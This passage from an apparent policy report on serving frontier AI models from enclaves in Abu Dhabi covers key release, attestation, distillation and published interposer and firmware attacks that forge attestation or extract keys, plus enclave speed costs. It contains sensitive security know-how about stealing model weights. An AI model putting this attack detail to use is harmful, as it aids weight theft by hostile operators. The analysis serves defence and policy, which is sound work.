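The gap was wider in hacking. K3 scored 32 percent on a benchmark of writing working exploits for recent flaws in V8, a piece of browser software, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The previous best open model scored 24 percent, and the closed models scored well above K3. In a longer attack scenario, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, as someone who stole the weights could also do. The results therefore show roughly what a thief could do with those models, not what a paying customer could do.

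Once a leading model has shown that a capability is possible, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge usually make it cheaper to reproduce, as *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains. More and more actors can then afford the capability without stealing it. Stolen weights are therefore worth most soon after a model's release, and how quickly they lose value depends on their use. A company that wanted a cheap coding assistant might find them useless within months. An intelligence service could use them to find hundreds of software flaws in the first few weeks and keep exploiting those flaws after the model was out of date.

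A developer could reduce what a thief would gain by serving each model from American sites first and sending it abroad some months later. In the meantime, foreign customers who wanted the newest model would have to connect to American data centers, and those with strict rules on where their data may go would have to wait.

### Distillation

A customer can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, the customer sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The copy is imperfect, and training it requires chips. CNAS (2026) reports that on April 23, 2026, a White House memorandum accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed a bill against the theft of American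 AI models.

Enclaves don't stop distillation, because the model's answers have to leave the enclave to be useful. The enclave decrypts the customer's question, runs the model and encrypts the answer so that only the customer can read it. If the customer is using the answers to train a rival model, even a flawless enclave will deliver them.

The location of the chips makes little difference for ordinary accounts, since a distiller can query a model in Virginia about as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. It matters more if the host government is a large customer. A ministry that rented a tenth of the site could collect answers in quantities that would look suspicious coming from a private account.

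To counter distillation, developers can limit requests, close suspicious accounts and hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing that reasoning to save bandwidth, which would also leave a distiller with less to train on. But to detect a distillation campaign, a developer usually has to read its customers' questions. An enclave can hide those questions from the developer as well as from the host, and a foreign ministry may insist on that. The developer would then have to run its detection software inside the enclave and agree with the ministry on what the software may report.

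## How a model would be served inside enclaves abroad

A developer and a foreign ministry that share an enclave have to agree on all the software in it, because neither can look inside once it is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out design principles for serving a model inside enclaves. The paper considers three parties: the owner of the model, the customer who sends it questions, and the company that provides the machines. At a site in the Gulf, the host state is a fourth party, and all four have to rely on the chipmakers.

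Suppose an American developer wants to serve a 1.4-terabyte model from machines in Abu Dhabi that a local company operates.

### Encrypting the weights at home

The developer encrypts the weights in the United States with one key, then encrypts that key with a second. The second key stays on a key server, a machine that carries out decryption requests without releasing the key. The encrypted weights can then be sent to Abu Dhabi and stored on ordinary disks.

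At this stage the developer relies only on its own staff and on the encryption. A thief who copied the disks could not read the files, but could keep them and hope to steal the key or break the cipher later. Readable copies in the United States are a more immediate danger, since a thief could get the weights from one badly protected backup without breaking the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying such copies after encryption. For the most dangerous models, a developer could also train inside an enclave, so that none of its own employees ever had direct access to the weights.

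The developer also prepares the program that will load and run the model. This program is not secret, and anyone who has the file can take it apart, so it must not contain the developer's keys. All the parties can read its source code to look for features that would leak weights or questions, but whoever compiles the program could add something that isn't in the source. To detect this, each party can compile the same source and check that the result is identical to the published file. Everyone still depends on the compiler and on any outside code in the program, which is a reason to keep the program small.

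### Starting a machine that the developer does not own

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how a server sets up an enclave. When a server in Abu Dhabi powers on, the operator's own operating system starts first. It creates a confidential virtual machine, an enclave that behaves like a complete computer, and assigns graphics processors to it. Those processors run only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

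As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The operator can still start the wrong program but cannot hide it. This measured start-up needs no connection to the United States, but it relies on trustworthy chips from Nvidia and from Intel or AMD, which make the main processors.

The chips then sign reports of these measurements. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company fuses a signing key that no software can read into each graphics processor at the factory. A verification service compares the reports from both kinds of processor with a list of known-good values. If the link to that service is down, or its reference data have expired, verification fails and the machine gets no key.

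A developer that uses Nvidia's verification service relies on Nvidia both to make the chip and to verify the chip's report. Outsiders can check only part of the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the system's design from scattered disclosures and experiments on the one open-source component, and fills some gaps with reasoned speculation. The AI developer Cohere instead uses an Intel verification service for its hosted product, Model Vault Encrypted, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. But Intel also makes some of the processors that such systems run on.

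The report describes the chips and their software but not the building they are in. If someone moved the server to another city, or opened it and attached a probe, the server could still produce a valid report as long as the chips and software stayed the same.

### Releasing the key

To request the key to the weights, the enclave then creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and includes the public key in its signed report. The key server checks the report, recovers the key to the weights and encrypts it with the enclave's public key. The operator carries these messages over its own network but cannot decrypt the reply, because the private key never leaves the enclave.

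Everything now depends on whoever controls the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for it:

- **The cloud company's own key service.** This is the easiest to set up, but anyone who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the rules and decrypt the weights. The cloud company could do the same, perhaps on its government's orders.
- **A machine that the developer owns.** The operator then has no rules to edit. The developer has to secure a long-distance connection and write software that checks attestation reports correctly, which is difficult.
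- **The enclave itself.** The keys never leave protected memory, and RAND's two highest security levels for weights in effect require this. But some current enclaves have no permanent storage, so keeping the keys through a restart is hard.

Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* is written for companies that run a developer's model on their own premises. It has the developer put its keys and release rules in a key store on those premises, which for this site would probably be in Abu Dhabi. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if only software rules protect a key server, another party that controls the server may be able to decrypt the weights.

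A developer can also keep its key server disconnected most of the time and connect it only when a machine needs to load the weights. That gives an attacker fewer chances to request a key unnoticed, but a machine that fails when it is night in California might have to wait until staff there can connect the server before it can reload the weights.

### Questions in, answers out

The enclave uses the key to decrypt the weights. In most current designs, the main processor decrypts them in its protected memory, then encrypts them again before sending them to the graphics processor, which decrypts them again. Both chips therefore have to be secure. If an accelerator could obtain the key directly, the main processor would not need to decrypt the weights, and the host's computer would only pass along data it could not read.

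A customer's software can check the enclave's report for itself and encrypt each question so that only the enclave can read it. The question enters and the answer leaves through a single narrow channel. If the customer trusts the operator, the encryption can end at the operator's gateway instead. The operator would then see the questions but still not the weights.

Even with full encryption, the operator can still see some information, including the timing and size of messages and the name of the model, according to Cohere's *Security Model*. The operator also needs to know whether the machines are healthy and how busy they are. Under Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the developer decides which events its software reports, and the operator decides whether to collect them. Logging of questions and answers is off by default.

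The enclave does not protect the weights from flaws in the program that runs inside it. That program has to process text from anyone with an account, which could include the host government, and a bug in how it handles that text could let an attacker run code inside the enclave, where the weights are decrypted. At this stage, the developer has to trust its own programmers more than the operator to keep the weights secure.

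### Updates, expiry and a cut cable

When the developer fixes such a bug, the new program has a new fingerprint. The developer adds it to the approved list and must also remove the old one. Otherwise the operator could run a saved copy of the flawed program, send a truthful report and receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

Removing a fingerprint does not affect machines that are already running. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so an operator could keep running a flawed version by not restarting the machine. The location of the key server matters most in such cases and when the link between the two countries is cut.

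| Situation when the link fails | Key server in California | Key store in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| A machine is about to start | It gets no key and cannot load the weights | It starts normally, if verification also works locally |
| A machine is serving customers | It continues | It continues |
| A machine restarts after a fault | It stays down until the link returns | It starts again |
| The developer has just withdrawn a flawed version | Running copies continue but cannot restart | The old version can also restart, until the site's verification data expire |

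Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the keys protecting the enclave's memory are lost when the operator shuts down the virtual machine or resets the graphics processor. If the key server were in California, a broken cable would therefore shut the site down gradually, as faults and maintenance forced one machine after another to restart. The developer could do the same by refusing key requests. A ministry that depended on the model would probably want the local key store, but the developer would then lose much of its power to withhold keys.

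The developer could instead give each key an expiry date. For example, its software would erase the weights unless a new authorization arrived every day. A seized machine would then stop within a day, as long as the new owner could not tamper with the software or its clock. However, a cable cut lasting two days would also stop every machine at the site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a similar rule in the hardware. A second processor beside each AI chip would block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. A blocked chip could not do any work, including training a model for its new owner.

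The operator can always stop the service by cutting the power or the network. Nvidia says its protection doesn't cover such attacks, and Cohere warns its customers about them.

### What the chips and racks protect

The weights have to be protected throughout the machine, including outside the main memory that Intel and AMD processors encrypt. Nvidia's chips encrypt traffic between the main processor and the graphics processor, and number the messages so that a recorded message is rejected if someone resends it.

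Servers usually contain a small extra computer for remote maintenance that can access nearly everything in the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Hopper and Blackwell, Nvidia's chip generations before Rubin, block this computer from customers' data and let it read only basic information about hardware health. In confidential mode, the chips also disable a debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing.

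The weights spend most of their time in the graphics processor's own memory. Jain and colleagues explain that the chip restricts who can read this memory but doesn't encrypt the data in it, because the chip has to read the weights constantly and encryption would slow it down too much. Someone who got past the access controls or attached a probe to the memory could read the weights.

Large models also need several graphics processors at once, so the links between them matter.

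| Nvidia system | Largest group of graphics processors protected together | Links between them |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (eight-chip server) | 8 | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (HGX B200 and B300) | 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, a whole rack | Encrypted |

In normal serving, the links between graphics processors mainly carry intermediate results, which can reveal something about customers' questions. They can also carry model weights when one processor loads them from another. The lack of encryption on these links in Hopper processors is therefore less serious than an unencrypted path from disk to processor would be, but a developer protecting its best model would still want the links encrypted.

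StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes the Rubin rack as the first to extend confidential computing across an entire rack, with encryption on every internal connection. The GB300-class chips that Washington approved for the Gulf are from the Blackwell generation, and Nvidia's description of multi-chip protection for Blackwell mentions eight-chip HGX machines but not the larger GB300 racks. A 1.4-terabyte model fits on eight chips of that generation, so a developer could serve it on HGX servers, which the description covers. A model too large for eight chips would need Rubin racks or additional encryption in software.

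Nvidia offers another arrangement for AI laboratories that run dedicated machines in someone else's building. The laboratory controls the entire server and all its software, and the building's owner has no access at run time. Nvidia describes the laboratory's own administrators as trusted, so a bribed employee would have more opportunity than with a confidential virtual machine.

The SL5 standard calls for more than these chips provide. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control access to its own memory, whereas Blackwell depends on the main processor's enclave for that. They also warn that a compromised host could take approved operations that may be harmless alone and run them in an order that leaks data. Possible remedies include firmware that accepts only approved sequences, or large fixed blocks of code that leave no separate operations to combine. Organizations would have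 to press chipmakers for such features years ahead, before the designs are final.

AI developers are nonetheless moving toward confidential inference, partly because customers want privacy. Nvidia has published a design for developers who want to place proprietary models on customers' premises. The LessWrong forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch confidential inference services by mid-2027. Designers who mainly want to protect customers' questions may put less effort into defending the model's weights against an attacker who owns the building.

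### The weight enclave

In the SL5 standard, a weight enclave is an isolated network, inside one building, that contains every machine with direct access to the weights. It is much larger than a processor enclave, which is a protected area on a chip. Only tested and signed software may run in the weight enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. The machines stand in shielded cabinets that reduce the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion. Processor enclaves would still protect the weights inside each machine.

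Thiergart and colleagues designed the network around the weight enclave for an AI company's own research, and as drafted it has no connection to the outside world. A site in Abu Dhabi that served paying customers would break that rule, no matter how good its chips were. The developer could use the weight enclave and put a controlled gateway in front of it, but could not then claim to meet the standard as written.

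Staffing would also be difficult. Only people with the highest of five company clearances may enter the protected area unescorted, and they must always enter in pairs. The standard does not specify how to screen non-American staff to an equivalent level. A developer could send Americans to Abu Dhabi, but they would be subject to Emirati law while there.

The standard's limit on outgoing data, enforced in hardware, is the last line of defense. One copy of the weights contains

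1.4 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 1.12 × 10¹³ bits.

Stealing 1.4 terabytes of model weights would take about 19 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second it would take about 13 days, which gives guards time to notice. The standard does not set a speed limit, so each organization chooses one that suits its models and the attackers it faces.

The limit works well for a research site that sends out short results. A busy public service needs more room. Suppose a million customers are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens per second. A token is a piece of a word, here about four bytes of text. Together the answers need

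1,000,000 × 50 × 4 bytes = 200 megabytes per second,

or 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief who could use all that capacity would have the weights in just under two hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the problem: their limit assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

Limiting each rack separately would help. If the site had 486 racks and divided the capacity equally among them, a thief who controlled one rack would need about 39 days. But a thief who found a flaw common to all the racks could take a different piece of the model from each and again need only two hours. Using the full capacity would interrupt the customers' answers, so a careful thief would go more slowly and hide the stolen data among the answers.

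The limit also does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, but the disk would hold only weights encrypted as described earlier. The standard itself uses encrypted disks for large transfers. It prohibits direct network connections between weight enclaves in different buildings, so a courier would carry the model from Virginia to Abu Dhabi on an encrypted disk.

Neither measure stops a host from reading the decrypted weights from a graphics processor and saving them to its own drive, because this doesn't require the network. The limit therefore mainly defends against remote hackers. It defends against the host only if the developer controls the building and what people carry out of it.

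### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, software by Jain and colleagues, is designed to defend against a thief who already has access to that memory. Popular serving programs store a model's weights in long, continuous blocks and read them in a regular order. This makes the model fast, but it also lets someone with a raw copy of the memory work out where each layer begins and reconstruct the model.

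CloakLM breaks up this pattern in three ways. It manages traffic between the main processor and the graphics processor so that an eavesdropper captures less. It shuffles the layers and the weights within them. It also scatters the weights across blocks of physical memory, while the serving program still reads them in the right order. In tests with Llama and Qwen models, it strongly resisted copying from memory or from the link between the processors, and ran at close to normal speed.

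The method needs no special hardware, so a developer could use it on chips without an enclave. But the weights remain readable, and a thief who obtains the map of where each block belongs can reassemble them. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret. They also assume that the operating system on the serving machine is trustworthy. On an ordinary server in Abu Dhabi, a local operator who controls that system could look up the map.

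Combining a processor enclave with CloakLM would make more sense for a foreign site. The enclave could hide the map from the operator, and someone who probed the memory would have to work out the map to recover the weights. A host state with time and good engineers might still do so, though perhaps too late for the weights to be worth much.

Tamper-resistant hardware would protect against the probe more directly. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth among priorities in AI security and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing the chip, its memory and the extra processor in one enclosure that would erase its secrets if anyone tried to open it. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

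## Laboratory attacks on enclaves and tests of their speed

The probe that such an enclosure would keep out is usually an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and its slot and can record or redirect the data passing through. Earlier research put the cost of a working setup at about $170,000, but in 2025 two groups of university researchers built theirs for between $50 and $1,000 and broke into enclaves on Intel and AMD processors.

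A developer serving a model from Nvidia chips depends on those processors too, since they host the confidential virtual machine.

### Attacks through the memory slot

Server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in an enclave's memory to the same result. Someone who records the memory traffic can recognize repeated values and sometimes work out a secret from them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call this a step back from Intel's older design for personal computers. Intel made the change so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

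Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, compared two of the attacks. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, used about $1,000 of equipment on a server with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current one. It let them forge attestation reports that looked like a genuine enclave's. Battering RAM cost under $50 and also altered memory traffic. Its designers could read and write an Intel enclave's memory and fake the attestation of AMD virtual machines.

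KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, said the attack needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard. The same team had broken AMD's protection in 2024 with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but Battering RAM got past them. According to SecurityWeek, the device used in the attack can sit unnoticed in the server, and no software or firmware update can stop it.

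TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The equipment cost under $1,000, using parts from secondhand marketplaces. The attack required control of the server's operating system and hardware, which a data center's operator normally has. Chuang and colleagues attacked a fully updated Intel server and extracted the key used to certify its attestation reports. They then ran programs without protection but still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. They also took signing keys from a program inside an enclave on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a new feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software.

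None of these teams read a model's weights out of a graphics processor. Jain and colleagues describe an older experiment, Hermes, in which an observer reconstructed an exact copy of a neural network from traffic on the link between the main processor and the graphics processor. Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts that link. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study of Nvidia's system, found that the system protects most of the data but leaves some information about the messages unencrypted.

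### An attack from software alone

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from which AMD's Milan generation of server processors derive their attestation keys. Their attack, BadFuse, does not require opening the server, but it does require full control of the host's software and firmware. Every operator has that control, and AMD's design is supposed to withstand it. With the root secret, an attacker can forge an attestation report for any firmware version, so installing newer firmware does not help. Another team had obtained the same kind of secret in 2021 by disturbing the processor's voltage, which usually requires opening the case.

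AMD replied in April 2026 that BadFuse required no action, because it begins with a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after making the chip. But the result covers only Milan, the first generation with this version of AMD's protection. A developer can refuse to send keys to Milan servers, and a new site in Abu Dhabi would probably use later processors.

Shen and Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported their findings to AMD and released their code, but a government's own researchers might keep such a discovery secret.

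| Attack | Hardware tested | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel third-generation Xeon, DDR4 | Physical | About $1,000 | Forged attestation | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers, DDR4 | Limited physical | Under $50 | Contents of Intel enclaves; forged AMD attestation | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
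| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5, DDR5 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; secrets from an AMD enclave | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD Milan | Control of software and firmware | No special hardware | Root secret for attestation | AMD: no action necessary |

### Why a forged report is worse than a leak

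If a spy with an interposer could only read data from one server in Abu Dhabi, copying a 1.4-terabyte model would be very slow. The TEE.fail equipment covered a single memory channel and did not reach the graphics processors' memory, which holds most of the weights.

A stolen attestation key would make that copying unnecessary. The operator already has the encrypted weights on its disks. It could use the stolen key to sign a false report describing an approved enclave, send the report from an ordinary machine and receive the key that decrypts the weights, because the key server could not distinguish the report from a real one. Limits on outgoing data are meant to slow the transfer of terabytes, so they would not stop anyone from taking a typical encryption key, which is 32 bytes long.

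The developer's records would show a normal request from an approved machine. The thief could repeat the request for each new model until someone revoked the attestation key.

The attestation key also would not have to come from a machine at the site. Chuang and colleagues found that a key taken from one machine could sign forged reports on any processor. If the developer's key server accepts every genuine Intel server, a spy could buy one secondhand and extract its key in a private laboratory. The spy would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key server, but not physical access to the guarded site in Abu Dhabi.

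If many machines share a secret, a leak from one can also compromise the others. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an enclave on the Secret blockchain network and used it to obtain the network's master key. A site where every rack uses the same key to decrypt the weights would have a similar weakness. That key opens only one version of a model, but an attacker with a forged report can also obtain the key to the next version.

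These demonstrations involved blockchain services and small AI applications. None of the teams attacked a frontier developer's key server, which could make additional checks.

### The makers' threat models

Intel and AMD do not promise to stop these attacks. In its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledges that the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but keeps physical attacks of this kind out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that it could not update the memory encryption in existing processors. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations because its threat model excludes physical attacks. It said the same in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which credits the Battering RAM researchers.

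A chip maker sometimes protects against an attack that it treats as out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released updates to protect against another attack that required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. AMD could fix this flaw because it was in firmware, which is easier to change than the way a processor encrypts its memory.

Nvidia's promise is broader. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic" physical attacks in its threat model and exclude only "sophisticated" ones. Their stated goal is to prevent interposers on the memory or the link to the graphics processor from leaking data or code. But they rely on Intel's or AMD's encryption to protect data in the server's main memory, and neither company promises that this encryption will withstand an interposer. A developer could read Nvidia's paper and believe it had protection that none of these companies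 provides.

The current version of that paper is from August 2025. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers had told Nvidia about TEE.fail in June. Nvidia may have kept wording from an earlier version.

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for an ordinary cloud service, whose operator guards the building and would lose customers if it stole from them. Chuang and colleagues write that users of enclaves must make sure they trust their cloud company. In the Gulf proposal, the developer would use the enclave because it does not fully trust the operator or the state that controls the building. An Ars Technica article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, criticizes companies that use enclaves for "exaggerated promises" about what the enclaves can do.

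### Guards, approved chips and newer hardware

The most direct defense is to keep people away from the memory slots. A developer could lock the servers in racks that reveal tampering, post guards and let only American staff open the machines. Nobody appears to have published a test of these measures against an interposer.

A site with 35,000 graphics processors, eight to a server, would have 4,375 servers. Intel requires a server to have at least eight memory modules to run its enclaves, so a site that used Intel processors would have at least 35,000 modules to guard. Staff would have to inspect the modules on arrival and after every repair. If a seal revealed tampering only a week later, that might be too late, because the thief could have decrypted the weights by then.

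Guards at the site also cannot stop an attacker from using a key extracted from a processor elsewhere. To prevent that, the developer needs a list of the individual processors it has installed and a key server that refuses all others. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists, along with checks on where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure users which data center a confidential virtual machine is running in. Location checks suit a customer who trusts the data center and worries about impostor machines elsewhere. They would reassure an American developer much less about a host state, because machines under its control would be in the expected place and pass the check.

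The developer would therefore need both the list, to reject any key from a secondhand server, and the guards, to protect the processors on the list.

| Defense | What it could prevent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, tamper-evident racks and US staff | Someone attaching a device at the site | No published test |
| A list of approved processors | Use of an attestation key from another machine | Blockchain projects are introducing it |
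| AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory | Reading by malicious host software | TEE.fail got around it with physical access |
| Encryption across a whole Rubin rack | Reading traffic between chips | No published physical test |
| Revoking attestation keys | Further use of a key known to be stolen | Intel has done it; outdated verifiers still accept the key |

Revocation is the only one of these defenses that has been tested publicly. The TEE.fail researchers set up a program that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key, and Intel updated its lists of revoked certificates in response. A verifier with the new list rejects the fakes, but the sample verification tool that came with the program had an old copy and continued to accept them. A developer would therefore have to refresh its list before every key release. The researchers had also disclosed that they had the key. A spy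 would keep that secret, so the developer would not know to revoke it.

Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks might help more. Their encryption of internal connections covers the 36 main processors, VentureBeat reported. Nvidia designed those processors itself, so a key stolen from an Intel or AMD server should not be enough to forge the processors' reports. The published attacks do not cover these racks, so it is unclear how well they would withstand an interposer or a probe on the graphics memory.

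Meta, which also uses enclaves, told Ars Technica that additional protections stop anyone from impersonating its servers. A frontier developer deciding where to put its weights would want to test such protections itself rather than rely on Meta's assurance.

### What enclaves cost in speed

Speed is a smaller problem. Two tests from 2026 measured how many tokens per second a server produced with its enclaves on and off. The B200 results below come from Asad and Grunseid, and the B300 results from NVIDIA. Both sources sell confidential computing or the chips for it.

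| Chips | Model | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34 to 39% |
| One B200, improved software | Qwen2.5-72B | Up to 32 requests at once, 256-token answers | About zero |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Same | About 3% |
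| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, 256-token answers | 14% |
| HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests at once, 1,024-token questions | 2.0 to 7.5% |
| HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests at once, 8,192-token questions | 1.0 to 3.6% |

The average performance loss across NVIDIA's 14 settings is just under 4 percent, so the 98 percent of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises reflects its better results. The 2026 measurements are a better guide to well-configured Blackwell servers than the older studies that Jain and colleagues cite, which put the added delay at roughly 10 to 20 percent.

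Software explains most of the difference between 39 percent and zero. In an enclave, each command from the main processor to the graphics processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a popular serving program sent about 185 commands for every step of writing an answer. That added

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Grouping the commands removes most of this cost. The other main improvement lets the graphics processor start its next step while the main processor is still copying the last one's results. Standard versions of the serving programs did not yet include this change, so an operator that simply switched the enclaves on could lose a third of its capacity.

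On a site with 35,000 chips, a 3 percent loss of speed would be equivalent to turning off 1,050 chips. A 35 percent loss would be equivalent to turning off 12,250, which would give the operator a strong reason to disable the enclaves.

Encryption of the links between graphics processors is harder to avoid. Reading a customer's question creates far more traffic on these links than writing the answer, so encryption slows short answers most. In tests run once at each length, the loss of speed fell from 14 percent with 256-token answers to 1 percent with 2,048-token answers. Models that reason at length before answering should therefore lose little speed. Training slows down more because the chips exchange data constantly. One training run in an eight-bit number format took 24 percent longer inside the enclaves, compared with 13 percent for the same model in a sixteen-bit format.

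Enclaves did not increase power consumption and used only 700 megabytes of each chip's memory. Loading a model was much slower, at 3.5 gigabytes per second per chip instead of 51.6. At those speeds, eight chips loading a 1.4-terabyte model in parallel would take about 50 seconds instead of three or four. A site that restarts its machines only occasionally could tolerate the delay.

Neither test covered a model spread over several servers, or the GB300 racks that the US government has approved for the Gulf. Large services often use one group of machines to process questions and another to generate answers, with a fast network between them. With enclaves on, Blackwell servers cannot send data directly from a graphics processor to the network. The data must take a slower, encrypted path through the main processor, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this affects performance. A newer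 standard for connecting devices to enclaves could restore the direct route. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, also expects the standard to reduce overhead once Linux and other software support it.

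## Evidence on whether training and inference can be kept apart

The enclave speed tests ran inference and training on the same eight-chip machine, and only the software differed. *DualPath* (2026), a paper on faster serving, describes modern AI data centers as supercomputers for both training and inference. In the Nvidia design it gives as an example, every graphics processor has its own 400-gigabit-per-second connection to the other servers. A company or state that promised only to serve models at such a site would still have equipment well suited to training them.

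### Inference inside training

To write one token of an answer, the chips pass the text through the model once, which takes roughly two operations per weight. Training on a token takes about six, because the chips must also work backward through the model to find how each weight should change. Pretraining consists almost entirely of these forward and backward passes, so it differs clearly from serving.

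Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, since the developer changes the weights using answers the model has just written. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) call this kind of training "inference-heavy". They assume that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent during pretraining.

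Suppose, for illustration, that chips reach 5 percent of peak speed while writing answers and 30 percent while changing the weights, and that the developer trains on every token the model writes. The chip time per token is then proportional to

2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 for writing, and 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20 for training.

Two-thirds of the chip time would go to inference, although the whole job is post-training. If the developer trained on only half the answers, inference's share would rise to 80 percent.

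Developers also run finished models to help build the next ones. Egan notes that more computing lets developers produce and refine more synthetic data, which is text a model writes for another model to learn from. Researchers at these companies also use models to write code. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month.

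A company with many sites can also easily move such jobs between them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has spent years building software that decides which workloads run on which chips at its various cloud providers. With such software, sending a research job to Abu Dhabi instead of Virginia could be a routine scheduling decision.

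### What a serving site could train

Take a site with 35,000 chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent of peak speed, they perform

35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million seconds,

or about 33 days. That is roughly a sixth of the estimated computing behind Grok 4, which the same site could match in seven months.

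The chip figure is about right for the Blackwell generation in sixteen-bit arithmetic. It is 2.5 times the peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ that Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's older H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100.

Such a site would need about 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's power use at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI estimates was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, 100 megawatts would run nearly 90,000 H100s, or about 36,000 of the faster chips. The real number could be higher, because newer chips do more work per watt than OpenAI's mix of old and new chips. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would have 50 times as much power.

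The 40 percent assumption is more optimistic. At 25 percent of peak speed the run would take 53 days, and at 15 percent it would take 88. Enclaves would add several days if a large cluster slowed as much as the single machine in the tests. A site that served customers by day could also train more gradually, setting aside half its chips for eight hours each night. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 200 nights at the original 40 percent.

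### Four borderline cases

**Generating answers abroad for training at home.** An American developer could post-train its next model in Virginia on answers the model generates on chips in Abu Dhabi. No weights would change in Abu Dhabi, so the site would count as inference-only under a narrow test. But it would need a copy of the unreleased model, and a new copy after each round of updates. This work should be classed as frontier training, because it sends abroad the model that separating training from inference was supposed to keep in the United States until release.

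If a released model writes the text instead, the site holds only what it would hold to serve customers, and the work is inference for research. Brookings would still treat it as frontier development. A ban on sending unreleased weights abroad would allow a released model to do this work there but not an unreleased one, and the developer's key server could enforce the ban. However, the developer decides when a model counts as released, and could release one to a few customers so that it can use the model in Abu Dhabi.

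**Fine-tuning inside an enclave.** A ministry might want to adapt an American model to its own documents. Take the model with 229 billion weights from the speed tests and a billion tokens of text. At six operations per weight and token, the job requires at most

6 × 2.29 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP,

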